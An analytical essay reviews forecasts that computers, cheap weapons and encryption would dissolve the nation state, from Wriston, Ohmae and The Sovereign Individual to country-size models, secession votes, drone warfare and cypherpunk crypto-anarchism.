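# Predictions that technology would dissolve the nation state, and how they have fared

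## What a nation state is and who predicted its end

A nation state is a government that claims the sole right to make law and use force over a territory and the people it counts as its nation. Such governments now divide nearly all the land on Earth among them. Since the 1980s, writers from banking, programming, management consulting, diplomacy and investing have predicted that computers and networks would weaken or end this form of government. They disagreed about a lot, but they generally expected that people would soon talk, trade, save and organise in places no government could reach. Some gave dates, several of which have passed.

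### The powers that make up a state

Susan Strange (1999), in *The Westfailure system*, described the modern order as one in which states claim a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence inside their borders and recognise one another's sovereignty, meaning final authority over a territory. The claim to legitimacy distinguishes states from gangs, which also use violence. Law and taxation depend on this monopoly, since people obey judges and pay taxes partly because police and bailiffs can force them to. Recognition comes from other governments, which decide whether to sign treaties with a state and accept its passports.

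States gained control of money later than their other powers. In the late seventeenth century, according to Strange, European states minted coins but had little control over which coins traders used, even at home. Governments began using paper promises to pay only around 1700, which let them borrow from their own societies and fight wars on credit.

In *Economics and the end of the nation-state*, Brock Dickinson draws on the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt to attribute states' victory over city-states and leagues of trading cities to administrative advantages. French kings could push one coinage and one set of weights across a large territory. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern European trading cities, tried to standardise its coins and largely failed. It also could not stop its members Hamburg and Danzig from opening their ports when it tried to control trade with the English.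 Anyone who predicts the end of the state therefore needs to explain who would standardise money and measures and enforce trade policy instead.

A state can lose one of its powers and keep the others. France gave up the franc for the euro and kept its army, courts and tax inspectors. Taiwan has all of those and its own currency, but only a dozen or so governments recognise it. In his 1999 book *Sovereignty*, the American political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four things people mean by the term: a government's actual control at home, its control over what crosses its borders, its freedom from outside interference, and its recognition by other governments. Forecasters often showed that states were losing control over what crosses their borders, then concluded that they were losing the other kinds of sovereignty too. State capacity is a separate idea, meaning what a government can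 actually do, such as collect taxes, enforce laws, keep order and gather information, whatever authority it claims on paper.

### A short chronology

Predictions of the state's end are older than the computer. Dickinson, citing the management writer Peter Drucker, lists Immanuel Kant, Karl Marx and Bertrand Russell among the people who made them. The digital versions run roughly like this:

- **1985:** Walter Wriston, a former chairman of Citibank, argues that global information flows have created a new situation, and that the American government has no structure for dealing with it.
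- **1988:** Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, writes a manifesto predicting that encryption will create markets no government can police.
- **1992 to 1997:** Wriston, Strange and four other writers argue from globalisation, the spread of trade, finance and communication across borders.
- **1996:** John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, tells governments that they have no sovereignty over the internet.
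- **1997:** James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg publish *The Sovereign Individual*, which, as Rhodes (2021), in *The march of the sovereign individuals*, recounts, gave 2025 as the year by which the failure of superstates would be evident.
- **2008:** Satoshi Nakamoto, a pseudonym, proposes Bitcoin, a currency that needs no bank, and activists in California found an institute to promote settlements at sea.
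- **2022:** The investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes the "network state", an online community that buys land and seeks diplomatic recognition.

### The writers who argued from globalisation

By the mid-1990s the decline of the state was close to a standard academic topic. In 1995 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted a whole issue to it, *What Future for the State?*, with essay titles such as "The Diminished Nation-State". Six writers stand out, partly because each expected something different to replace the state.

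Wriston (1992), who knew the question from banking, pointed out in *The Twilight of Sovereignty* that traders in hundreds of dealing rooms now saw every government announcement at the same moment and repriced the currency at once. He called this the "Information Standard" and thought it had replaced both the gold standard and the Bretton Woods agreements on exchange rates. In his account, traders' constant judgments take over the state's power to set the value of its money. A government could abandon gold, but Wriston saw no way for it to leave the new arrangement. That claim was too strong, because in September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, Malaysia fixed its exchange rate and temporarily stopped foreign investors from withdrawing their money. It kept the fixed rate until 2005. Wriston was more cautious about the state itself, and in the preface he denied that it would disappear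 and expected more countries to form.

Kenichi Ohmae, in *The End of the Nation State* (1995), went further, at least in his title. Ohmae, a former partner at the consultancy McKinsey, called nation states "little more than bit actors" in the global economy and argued that national averages describe nobody. He noted that average output per head was $317 in China but $5,695 in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. He expected "region states" of roughly five to twenty million people to become the economic units that matter. Some would cross borders, such as the one linking Phuket in Thailand, Medan in Indonesia and Penang in Malaysia. But in a 1993 article Ohmae had already said that region states threaten no nation's political borders and need no armies. His thesis is therefore a fairly plausible one about economic geography, but it has little bearing on who makes law. Shenzhen is also an awkward example,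 because the Chinese government created it in 1980 as a special zone, an area where a state lets different commercial, tax or legal rules apply.

The French diplomat Jean-Marie Guéhenno had a theory of power rather than of trade. Guéhenno (1997), in *The Topology of Sovereignty*, compared the new technologies to the printing press, which had helped to create national languages and, eventually, national states. He expected the reverse this time. Power over territory is a pyramid, in which the person at the top commands the most people. In a network, he argued, power depends on how many people one is in contact with, and influence replaces control. His earlier book, *The End of the Nation-State*, gave this a dark ending: a world-wide order with no centre, which he called imperial, where procedure replaces politics and individuals conform without anyone forcing them. A. J. Bacevich, reviewing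 the book in First Things' *Thinking Big*, found it "unencumbered by evidence, data, or corroboration". One of Guéhenno's claims was specific enough to check. He warned that China would control only "an empty shell" in Hong Kong if it meddled with the territory's rules. Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020, and Hong Kong has remained one of the world's large financial centres. (Guéhenno was talking mainly about economic rules, so this counts only partly against him.)

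Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, made the boldest prediction of the six. In *Being Digital* (1995), he expected the nation state to evaporate "like a moth-ball which goes from solid to gas directly" and a "global cyberstate" to take over eventually. Caslon Analytics' *the state* quotes this passage to dispute it. Negroponte also thought nationalism would have no more room than smallpox. He was milder in his epilogue, which is in Elon University's database of early internet forecasts, where he predicted that governments fifty years on would be "both larger and smaller".

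Strange did not expect anything to neatly replace the state. In *The Retreat of the State*, Strange (1996) argued that some authority had passed to multinational firms and some had disappeared, because impersonal markets now settled matters that governments used to decide. She called the result "a yawning hole of nonauthority" and counted mafias, the big accounting firms and international bureaucrats among those who gained from the change. An obvious objection is that governments regulate daily life more than ever. Strange answered that this activity gives a false impression of power, which depends on whether governments can still bring about the outcomes they want. Her answer is reasonable, but it makes her thesis hard to refute, since her thesis would fit both a busy state and an idle one.

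In *Power Shift*, a 1997 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Jessica Mathews expected states to share power with businesses, international organisations and citizens' groups. She argued that cheap communication favours networks over hierarchies such as governments. As evidence, she cited the 1992 climate treaty. Citizens' groups set its original goal, proposed most of its structure, and helped delegates finish it in 16 months despite opposition from the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia. She also noted that currency traders moved $1.3 trillion a day, more than the total foreign exchange reserves of all governments. Mathews thought the international system would be profoundly different in fifty years, that is, by 2047. She was also the most candid of the forecasters about the risks, writing that only states can impose order and tax, and that severely weakened states breed conflict. Her assumption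 that states posed a shrinking military threat to one another looks much weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Of the six, only Negroponte plainly predicted that the state would vanish, and even he hedged elsewhere. The others mostly described states that had lost some control over money, firms or information, but they or their publishers chose titles that suggested something more final.

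### What the sceptics replied

Linda Weiss, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, observed in *Globalization and State Power* that many definitions of globalisation already include the retreat of the state, so writers could assume it without checking whether it had happened. She examined industrial policy, social policy and financial liberalisation, and found that domestic institutions still shaped the outcomes. In *The Myth of the Powerless State*, Weiss (1998) added that some of the most successful economies relied on an active state, which made state capacity an advantage in world markets.

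The claim that states are losing sovereignty assumes that they once had it. Krasner argued that they had never been as sovereign as people suppose, because rulers who wanted to stay in power broke the rule of non-interference whenever it suited them. In an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2001), he predicted that globalisation would change the scope of state authority without producing a fundamentally new way of organising political life. Much of his dispute with Strange is about the baseline. She compared the governments of the 1990s with the post-war welfare states, which ran their national economies fairly closely, while he looked back over several centuries of defaults, invasions and broken treaties. Both comparisons are fair, but only Krasner's bears on whether the state as a form of government will end.

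### The argument most forecasts share

Most of these predictions, including the later ones from programmers and investors, rest on the same reasoning. Governments' power depends on finding things and holding on to them. They can tax a farm or a factory because officials can see it and the owner cannot easily move it. Computers turn wealth and speech into information, which is easy to hide and move. Exit (moving oneself or one's money, data or business out of a jurisdiction rather than trying to change it) therefore becomes easy, and governments must compete for people they used to command.

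Wriston gave the clearest examples. He borrowed one from the writer George Gilder, who contrasted a steel mill, whose output any inspector can measure, with a person at a workstation designing a microchip that can get past every export control. Wriston's own example was a person who could write a program worth a billion dollars in revenue and walk past any customs officer with nothing to declare.

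Customs officers cannot see the programmer's skill, but governments can see the billion dollars, because customers pay through banks, the company has a registered address, and the programmer lives in a house. Banks, like internet providers and app stores, are intermediaries, firms that stand between users and that a government can order to act. The microchip example has fared even worse. Wriston correctly noted that little of a chip's cost is raw material or ordinary labour, and that most of it goes into design and highly specialised equipment. But very few firms can make that equipment, and since October 2022 the United States has used this to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

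People also move less easily than their money. In *Networking Nation-States*, published in The National Interest, James Bennett gave reasons why citizens put up with demanding governments, though he was broadly sympathetic to the idea that networks would constrain governments. Israelis tolerate heavy taxes and regulation because leaving Israel would mean leaving their community, and Singaporeans tolerate an intrusive government because it has visibly made them safe and prosperous. Technology does little to reduce what these citizens would lose by leaving.

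### Four tests, and one forecast

Forecasts of this kind bundle a technical claim with a political one. Four questions help to separate them:

1. Did the technology arrive?
2. Did many people use it as the forecaster predicted?
3. Did the state lose the power that the forecaster named?
4. Did this happen by the date given?

In a passage of his book that Elon University records, Negroponte predicted that people would socialise in "digital neighborhoods" where physical space no longer mattered, and that within twenty years the view from a window might be five thousand miles away. He also predicted that as people connected, many of the values of the nation state would give way to those of both larger and smaller electronic communities.

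By 2015 the video calls and streamed television that Negroponte predicted were ordinary in rich countries and spreading fast elsewhere. His further idea, that a book by William Buckley could be turned into a conversation with him, became possible only with chatbots. People also used the technology much as Negroponte expected. Facebook alone had about 1.5 billion monthly users by the end of 2015.

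The political half is harder to score, because "values" is not a power whose loss can be measured. Negroponte's remark about nationalism and smallpox is easier to judge, and it was wrong. In 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union after a campaign in which, as Rhodes notes, the appeal to the nation state was central. Three years earlier, in a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2013), Negroponte called nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet", so by his own account it had not disappeared as smallpox had. The forecast therefore missed its 2015 date, while his looser prediction about the size of governments runs to 2045.

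He was right about online neighbourhoods, but he wrongly assumed that they would compete with national loyalty, when people could just as easily use them to express it. Mathews saw this possibility in 1997, when she wrote that the same networks could amplify political and social fragmentation.

Sceptics could also be wrong about the technology. A contributor to Foreign Policy's *Myths of the Global Information Village* (1997) doubted that a global network for sharing knowledge would ever exist, because CNN International reached only 3 per cent of the world's population and most people had no television. A large majority of people are now online, mostly through phones, and the states they live in still exist.

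## Whether cheaper weapons and computers make states smaller

Most forecasters of the 1990s expected governments to weaken because money and information could escape their control. *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson, an American financier, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times* of London, argued instead that the size of governments depends on the "returns to violence", meaning how much a group gains by organising force on a larger scale. On this view, big governments absorb their neighbours when big armies reliably beat small ones, and break up when small groups can defend themselves or do a lot of damage cheaply.

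Davidson and Rees-Mogg's main historical example is gunpowder. Before siege guns, a local lord behind a stone wall could defy a king for months. Cannon ended that, and only rulers with a large territory to tax could afford cannon, powder and drilled infantry. They thought the nation state had grown on this advantage for five centuries and that the microprocessor would now reverse the process. Wealth would move into computer networks, where encryption would keep soldiers from seizing it. Small groups would also be able to fight large ones, because microprocessing "reduces the size that groups must attain in order to be effective" in using violence. The claim about encrypted wealth depends on governments' power to tax, and the claim about fighting can be checked against borders and wars.

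They expected violence to become more random and local, organised crime to grow, and large states to split into "fragmented, overlapping sovereignties". They thought small jurisdictions would do best, since an enclave can more easily offer attractive terms to able people than a continent can. The crime forecast was wrong about the rich countries they had most in mind. The FBI counted about 611 violent crimes per 100,000 Americans in 1997 and about 360 in 2024. The forecast was closer for Mexico, where the homicide rate more than tripled between 2007 and 2018, and for Haiti, where gangs control most of the capital. Ransomware, which small gangs use to extort money from hospitals and city governments on other continents, is also close to what they described.

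### Protection as a business

The idea that a government is a kind of business came from Frederic Lane, an economic historian of medieval Venice. In a 1958 article, "Economic Consequences of Organized Violence", Lane pointed out that every enterprise has to pay for protection against robbery and destruction, and he treated governments as the producers who sell it. Merchants who got protection more cheaply than their competitors kept the difference as profit, which Lane called "protection rent". Davidson and Rees-Mogg adopted this idea and predicted that competition would force governments to treat people as customers rather than victims of a "shakedown racket".

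But Lane also thought that protection is a natural monopoly, at least on land. Two protectors in the same territory have to spend money fighting each other, so one alone can do the job for less. Davidson and Rees-Mogg forecast both many small states and overlapping sovereignties, and Lane's argument is compatible with the first but hard to reconcile with the second.

George Orwell had set out a simpler theory of weapons in "You and the Atom Bomb" (*Tribune*, October 1945). He proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive tend towards despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Davidson and Rees-Mogg, by contrast, blamed gunpowder for the rise of the large state. The two accounts differ because Orwell cared whether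 people could resist their own rulers, while Davidson and Rees-Mogg cared how much territory a ruler needed in order to survive other rulers. Cheap muskets can help a crowd against its king and also give a king who can pay fifty thousand musketeers an advantage over his rivals.

Orwell expected the atomic bomb to leave two or three super-states in charge of the world because it was so expensive to make. He thought a bomb as cheap to make as a bicycle might have ended national sovereignty. He was largely right about the United States and the Soviet Union for the next 45 years, but the number of countries roughly doubled over the same period. The Tufts Daily's *Economics of the size of nations* (2005) gives 76 independent countries at the end of the Second World War, and the United Nations had 159 members in 1990. Most of the new countries were former colonies with small armies. If the price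 of the dominant weapon determined the size of states, the atomic age should have produced fewer and larger ones.

### A model of the best size for a country

Economists came to the same question without starting from weapons. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore weighed the savings from sharing a government among many people against the friction of governing people who want different things. David Friedman, reviewing their later book for the Independent Institute, called that friction the "one size fits all problem". In the simplest version of the model, the cost of a country to its average citizen is:

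cost per head = k/s + g·a·s/4

- **s** is the size of the country, measured by its population.
- **k** is the fixed cost of having a government at all, such as a parliament, a currency and a military command. It does not depend on population, so each citizen's share is k/s.
- **g** is the benefit a citizen gets from a government that matches their preferences exactly.
- **a** is the rate at which this benefit shrinks as the government moves away from what the citizen wants.

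The 4 comes from the average distance between citizens and their government. Suppose citizens stand evenly spaced in a line, in order of their political tastes, with the government at the midpoint. The nearest citizen is at distance zero and the furthest at s/2, so the average distance is s/4.

As a country grows, k/s falls and g·a·s/4 rises. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out, which happens when k/s² = g·a/4. Solving for s gives the best size:

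s* = 2√(k/(g·a))

Staal (2006) generalized Alesina and Spolaore's model in *Country size and publicly provided goods*. His condition for the best size reduces to this same formula when g is fixed and each citizen pays k/s in tax.

If a government has a fixed cost k of $100 billion a year, and g·a is $1,000 per head for each million people of distance, the best size is 20 million people, who each bear $5,000 in fixed costs and an average of $5,000 in dissatisfaction. In the simplest form of the forecast of smaller states, technology then cuts k to a quarter, or $25 billion. Because the best size varies with the square root of k, it halves to 10 million, and the total cost per head falls from $10,000 to $5,000.

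In the same example, borders might also stay where they are. If the country of 20 million does not split after k falls, its citizens bear $6,250 each, instead of the $5,000 they would bear after a split. They are still much better off than before, and splitting would save them only another $1,250 each. A long dispute over debts, pensions and the army could easily cost more than that.

Under majority voting, countries in this model settle at √(2k/(g·a)), about 71 per cent of the best size, s*, or roughly 14 million people in the example. They are too small because people near a border count what they gain by leaving and ignore the higher taxes they impose on those who stay. Alesina and Spolaore therefore predicted that there would be more countries than is best, and that the number would grow as democracy spread.

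Staal pointed out a serious problem with the simple formula. Public spending in 17 industrial countries rose from 10.7 per cent of national income around 1870 to 45.6 per cent in 1996. If this counts as a rise in k, countries should have grown larger, but their number rose from 62 in 1914 to about 190. In Staal's version, the benefit of government grows with its spending, so as spending rises, people care more about getting the kind of government they want, and countries shrink. A technology that shrank governments would then make countries larger, the opposite of what Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected.

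### What technology would have to change

In the simple model, only a fall in k or a rise in g·a makes countries smaller. Computers mostly cut a different cost, that of serving each additional citizen, such as processing one more tax return. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore 2012) uses three regions of equal population to show why this cost does not affect the size of countries. Each independent region pays its own fixed cost plus a cost per inhabitant. If the three unite, they split one fixed cost three ways and pay the same cost per inhabitant as before. Union therefore saves each inhabitant two-thirds of their share of the fixed cost, whatever the cost per inhabitant is.

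Software can lower fixed costs too. Estonia, with fewer than 1.4 million people, runs nearly all its public services online, and Finland adopted the data-exchange system Estonia built. But Estonia still relies on NATO troops, including a British-led battlegroup, because software has not made it cheap for a small country to deter Russia.

*The Sovereign Individual* and the economists' work overlap most directly on defence. In *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore (2000) added war to their model. When citizens of two countries clash over something valuable, each side's share depends on its country's military spending relative to the other's. In equilibrium, a larger country spends less on defence per head, and the size of countries becomes √(2K/(g − p·e)). K is again the fixed cost of government, g corresponds to g·a above, p is the chance of conflict,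 and e is the amount at stake for each person. When p·e reaches three-quarters of g, countries are twice as large as they would be without conflict.

Danger makes states bigger, since people want more taxpayers behind them and fewer foreigners to fight. Spolaore links this to an old observation by Sallust and Machiavelli that fear of an outside enemy holds a republic together. For the forecast to hold, cheap weapons would have to weaken the link between total spending and victory, not just make war common. A country with a tenth of its rival's budget would need to expect far more than a tenth of its rival's results.

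Trade offers a rival explanation for small states. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg argued in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* that trade barriers favor large countries, because a country's borders then set the size of its market. Under free trade, a small country can sell worldwide. They tested this and found that the economic benefit of size depends on openness to trade, and that trade regimes have influenced when new states appear. Trade explains the growing number of states after 1945 better than the price of weapons does.

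### Canada, Belgium, Italy and the United Nations

Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected Canada, Belgium and Italy to break up, which makes that part of their theory easy to test. They wrote that "it seems only a matter of time until a secession referendum dissolves Canada", and thought this would stir up secessionists in the Pacific Northwest of the United States.

In 1997 it was reasonable to fear that states would break up. In October 1995, 49.4 per cent of Quebec's voters had backed a proposal for sovereignty. But Quebec has not voted on it again, and Canada is still one country, although separatists in Alberta were campaigning in 2025 for their own referendum. Bart De Wever, the leader of the main Flemish nationalist party, which wants an independent Flanders, became Belgium's prime minister in February 2025. Italy's Northern League dropped "Northern" from its campaign name before the 2018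 election and became a national party.

The United Nations had 185 members in 1997 and has 193 now, but five of the eight additions (Switzerland, Kiribati, Nauru, Tonga and Tuvalu) were countries that already existed. Only Timor-Leste, Montenegro and South Sudan were new, and no country has joined since 2011. Membership had risen by 26 between 1990 and 1994, mostly because the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up. Davidson and Rees-Mogg saw this increase as the start of a trend, but it was nearly over when they published.

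Even a rising number of states would be weak evidence for the prediction that technology would dissolve the nation state, because secessionists usually want a nation state of their own, with an army and a seat at the UN.

### Votes and wars

| Where and when | Vote for independence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste, 1999 | 78.5% | Independent in 2002, after Indonesian-backed militias rampaged and an Australian-led force intervened |
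| Montenegro, 2006 | 55.5% | Independent within weeks |
| South Sudan, 2011 | 98.8% | Independent that July, at war with itself by 2013 |
| Scotland, 2014 | 44.7% | Still in the United Kingdom |
| Iraqi Kurdistan, 2017 | about 93% | Iraqi forces took the oil city of Kirkuk within a month |
| Catalonia, 2017 | about 90%, on a turnout of about 43% | Spain dismissed the regional government |
| New Caledonia, 2018, 2020 and 2021 | 43%, 47% and 3.5% | Still French; independence parties boycotted the last vote |
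| Bougainville, 2019 | about 98% | Still part of Papua New Guinea; its leaders aim for independence in 2027 |

In the three regions that became independent, the existing government had agreed to hold a vote and accept the result, and in Timor-Leste foreign troops enforced the result. Huge majorities in Kurdistan did not bring independence, because Baghdad had the stronger army and no outside power would fight for the Kurds. Cheap weapons and computers did not decide any of these outcomes.

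Rich regions have been especially reluctant to leave. In their 2015 E-International Relations article *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, Alesina and Spolaore gave reasons to expect more secession. Democracies find it harder to hold minorities by force, NATO has made defence cheap for its small members, and the European Union gives its own a large market. The article also noted reasons to stay, including the risk of losing trade. Canadian provinces trade far more with one another than with the United States, despite a free-trade agreement, and Scots stayed partly because London promised them more autonomy. Alesina and Spolaore forecast continued demand for independence if the world stayed "democratic, peaceful and open", a condition that has looked less secure since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

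Most armed separatists have lost. Russia retook Chechnya after 1999, and Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009. Kosovo broke away from Serbia after NATO bombed Serbia on its behalf. More than a hundred governments have recognised Kosovo, but it has no UN seat. South Ossetia and Abkhazia broke away from Georgia with the support of Russian troops.

In *Sovereign Nonsense*, a review published by the RadicalxChange foundation, the economist Glen Weyl (2022) observed that secession was fairly common in the period that Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought most favourable to the centralised state, and became almost impossible in the period when they expected it to spread. He added that it now succeeds mainly in poor countries or where great powers are fighting by proxy, whereas Davidson and Rees-Mogg had expected the great powers to fade.

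Weyl also denied that the book was original. J. C. R. Licklider, a pioneer of the internet, had described most of the technology in 1979, Neal Stephenson had put it in his 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, and Silicon Valley's followers of Ayn Rand had long held the politics. And he found basic errors of fact. Peru's economy did not grow faster than any other in 1994, as the book has it, but came ninth. (Weyl slipped too. He wrote that Canada's public debt had never exceeded its national income, but on the gross measure that the International Monetary Fund uses it did in 2020 and 2021.)

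His larger complaint was that admirers of the book, such as the investor Peter Thiel, can present a world they want as inevitable. This is a fair warning about how people use the book, but it has no bearing on whether the forecasts are true.

### Cheap drones and missiles since 2022

Weyl published his review five weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so it predates the best evidence for the theory. Since then, small, poor forces have used cheap guided weapons to do things that once needed a navy or an air force.

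The Houthis, an armed movement that controls north-western Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. By mid-2025 they had targeted more than a hundred and sunk four. Shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead, and Egypt lost more than half its Suez Canal revenue in 2024. An Iranian-designed one-way attack drone is estimated to cost about $20,000 to $50,000, while the naval missiles that American destroyers fired at such drones cost around $2 million each. In March 2025 the United States began a bombing campaign that cost over $1 billion in its first weeks. It ended in May with a truce that covered American ships, and in July the Houthis sank two freighters.

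The Houthis, a movement from Yemen, closed the Red Sea trade route to most traffic, and the US Navy could not fully reopen it. Yemen is one of the poorest countries in the world, and the US Navy is the strongest navy. This is very close to what Davidson and Rees-Mogg had in mind.

But the Houthis are not a small group in the sense the theory requires. They govern about two-thirds of Yemen's people and collect taxes and customs duties. UN experts estimated that they had about 350,000 fighters in 2024. Iran supplied many of their missile and drone parts. They also want to rule Yemen, not dissolve it. Their weapons let them deny the sea to others, which is much easier than protecting it. In Lane's terms, they have raised the price of protection for everyone else without becoming a cheaper supplier.

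Ukraine has shown that a weaker state can hold off a stronger one. Its naval drones and missiles pushed Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western Black Sea, though Ukraine had almost no warships. In June 2025 it smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on trucks and hit strategic bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front. But Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024, and it relied on conscription, heavy taxes and tens of billions of dollars from allies to fight the war. Although a hobbyist can afford one drone, a drone war uses up thousands every day, which again favours whoever has factories and a treasury.

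Syria is the clearest case of a small force beating a state. In late 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that ran one province, used home-made drones among other weapons and took Damascus in under two weeks. Bashar al-Assad's army was already weak, and his allies were busy elsewhere. The victors took over the Syrian state without changing its borders. Their leader became president and set about bringing the Kurdish-led north-east back under the capital's control.

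States also buy drones. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli models to defeat the Armenian forces of Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway region, in 2020. It took the rest of the region in 2023, and the region's government formally dissolved itself on 1 January 2024. In Myanmar, rebels with converted commercial drones overran many army posts in 2023, but the junta then bought its own drones and jammers and recaptured several towns in 2025.

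Orwell wrote that a simple weapon gives "claws to the weak" only as long as there is no answer to it. By 2025 Ukraine was shooting down attack drones with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, and American jets were using guided rockets at a small fraction of the price of a naval missile. These defences narrow the gap in cost per shot between attack and defence, but they still need radars, trained crews and large stockpiles, which are fixed costs of the kind that k measures. If cheap attack weapons make every country buy a national air defence, k rises, and so does the best size of a country.

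Governments have behaved as if size still matters in defence. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, and more than twenty European countries have joined a German-led scheme to buy air defences together. Small countries can get the benefits of size through such arrangements without merging. Alliances might also make secession look safer to Scots or Catalans, but only if the alliance agrees to let them in.

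### Right in direction, early in date

Defenders of *The Sovereign Individual* usually say that it described the right trends but expected them too soon. In 2021, Rhodes credited the book with foreseeing automated drones, information warfare and a nationalism that appeals to low-skilled workers as the welfare state weakens, but found several of its specific predictions inaccurate. Davidson and Rees-Mogg allowed some time for their predictions, saying that the information revolution would happen "within a lifetime", which could extend to the 2070s. They compared it with changes that took centuries, and said the nation state took five centuries to grow.

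The predictions may only be early, but in that case the trend should already be moving in the predicted direction. The creation of new states has almost stopped. The European Union had 15 members in 1997 and has 27 now, even after Britain left, and NATO has grown from 16 members to 32. Rich regions that could vote to leave have mostly voted to stay. Davidson and Rees-Mogg gave near dates as well as distant ones, and expected the state to shrink radically "early in the new millennium", so allowing a lifetime for the change does not cover all their predictions.

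The argument that it is too early to judge the forecast is stronger for weapons. Cheap precision weapons spread widely only in the last decade, so someone who counts from 2022 can fairly say that four years are too few. Small forces can now hurt large states more than they could in 1997, as the fighting in the Red Sea showed. But for the forecast about the size of states to come true, a small force would have to use cheap weapons to take territory from a capable state and then hold it without a great power's help.

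## Encryption and anonymous markets

Encryption gives individuals a kind of protection that cheap drones do not. A state can shoot back at a small force that attacks it with drones, but its army cannot force open a well-encrypted message, which any cheap computer can produce. Davidson and Rees-Mogg relied on this when they predicted that soldiers would be unable to seize wealth held on networks. Programmers in California had made the same argument in more detail almost a decade earlier.

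### What May and Hughes claimed

Timothy May's *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988) predicted that two people would soon be able to talk, trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal names. Encryption would hide what they said, chains of relays would hide who they were, and they would rely on each other's reputations instead of courts. Governments would be unable to tax or regulate these deals because they could not find the parties. May expected all this to become cheap and "essentially unstoppable" within ten years, by 1998. He accepted that spies, extortionists and people hiring killers would use the same tools.

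May (1992) recalled reading the manifesto aloud that September at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, the programmers and writers who wanted cryptography to protect individuals from governments. His claims varied with the occasion. When May reposted the manifesto to another mailing list in November 1993, he forecast "a nearly total collapse in taxation abilities", but added that a Lockheed employee or a Safeway cashier would still pay taxes. He expected the collapse to come from a tax revolt, as word spread that consultants and writers were hiding their income.

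May (1994) was more careful in *The Cyphernomicon*, a book-length set of questions and answers. He denied having claimed that the tax system would collapse totally or overnight, and he limited his black markets to "items that can be moved through cyberspace". He also called his views an examination of implications more than a prediction, although his manifesto uses "will" throughout.

Eric Hughes, another founder, made a narrower case in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), which defined privacy as the power to choose what one reveals and to whom. Someone who buys a magazine with cash does not need to tell the shop who they are, and Hughes wanted electronic payments and messages to work the same way. He shared May's confidence that cryptography would spread over the whole globe whatever the law said. But his argument did not require the state to shrink, and he thought privacy would become widespread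 only as part of a social contract. May recognised this difference in *The Cyphernomicon*, where he described one camp that expected encryption to preserve existing freedoms and another, his own, that expected it to make new kinds of transaction possible.

### How the parts work

Older ciphers had a practical weakness, which was that the two parties first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption, which American researchers published in the 1970s, removed it. Each person has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that they keep. The RSA method works like this, with numbers far too small for real use:

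1. Bob multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. He publishes 33 and the number 3 as his public key. From the two primes he also works out a private number, 7.
2. Alice wants to send him the number 4. She raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
3. Bob raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is Alice's message.

An eavesdropper who has seen 33, 3 and 31 needs Bob's private number, and the known way to get it is to split 33 back into its primes. That is easy for 33, but real keys have more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly split one. Bob can also use his private number to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with his public key.

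Encryption alone does not hide the fact that Alice is writing to Bob. To hide that, the cypherpunks used remailers, computers that forward email after removing the sender's address, an idea the cryptographer David Chaum had published in 1981. Tor, a network that grew out of research at the US Naval Research Laboratory, applies a similar method to web traffic. Alice's software wraps her message in three layers of encryption and sends it through three relays, each of which can remove one layer. The first relay has Alice's address but not the destination, and the last has the destination but not Alice's address. Tor can also hide the location of a website. Its main weakness is that an observer who can watch both ends of the chain can match the time data leaves Alice with the time it arrives. Remailers could prevent this by delaying and shuffling messages, but web pages have to load quickly.

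May combined encryption and relays in an example about a dating advertisement. Alice creates a new public key and posts it in her advertisement through remailers. Bob encrypts his reply with her key and posts it in a public place, also through remailers. Anyone can download the replies, but only Alice can read Bob's, and neither of them knows who or where the other is.

A key can also serve as a lasting false name. If a seller signs many deals with the same key, buyers can rate the seller without knowing who it is. For larger sums, May proposed an escrow agent who holds the payment until the buyer is satisfied. He reasoned that the agent would stay honest as long as her reputation was worth more than the money she could steal.

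May's condition can be made more exact. Suppose a market sells T dollars' worth of goods a day, charges a fee of c on each sale and holds each payment for d days. At any moment it is holding T·d of its customers' money. If the operator expects to stay in business for another L days, honest trading will bring in c·T·L. Stealing therefore pays better when

L < d/c

If a market holds buyers' payments for ten days and charges a 5 per cent fee, the money it holds equals 200 days of fees. This is true whatever the turnover, so a large market is no safer than a small one. An operator who expects to be in prison within 200 days gains more by stealing the held payments than by continuing to collect fees, so police can damage a market just by making arrest look likely. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest drug markets, disappeared with about $12 million.

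### The American dispute of the 1990s

May expected governments to fight, and thought only police-state methods could stop encryption. The first big test came in April 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the scheme. The chip attached a block of data to each call so that investigators could identify the key, but protected this block with only a 16-bit checksum. A modified device could try false blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway, and the government soon gave up on the chip.

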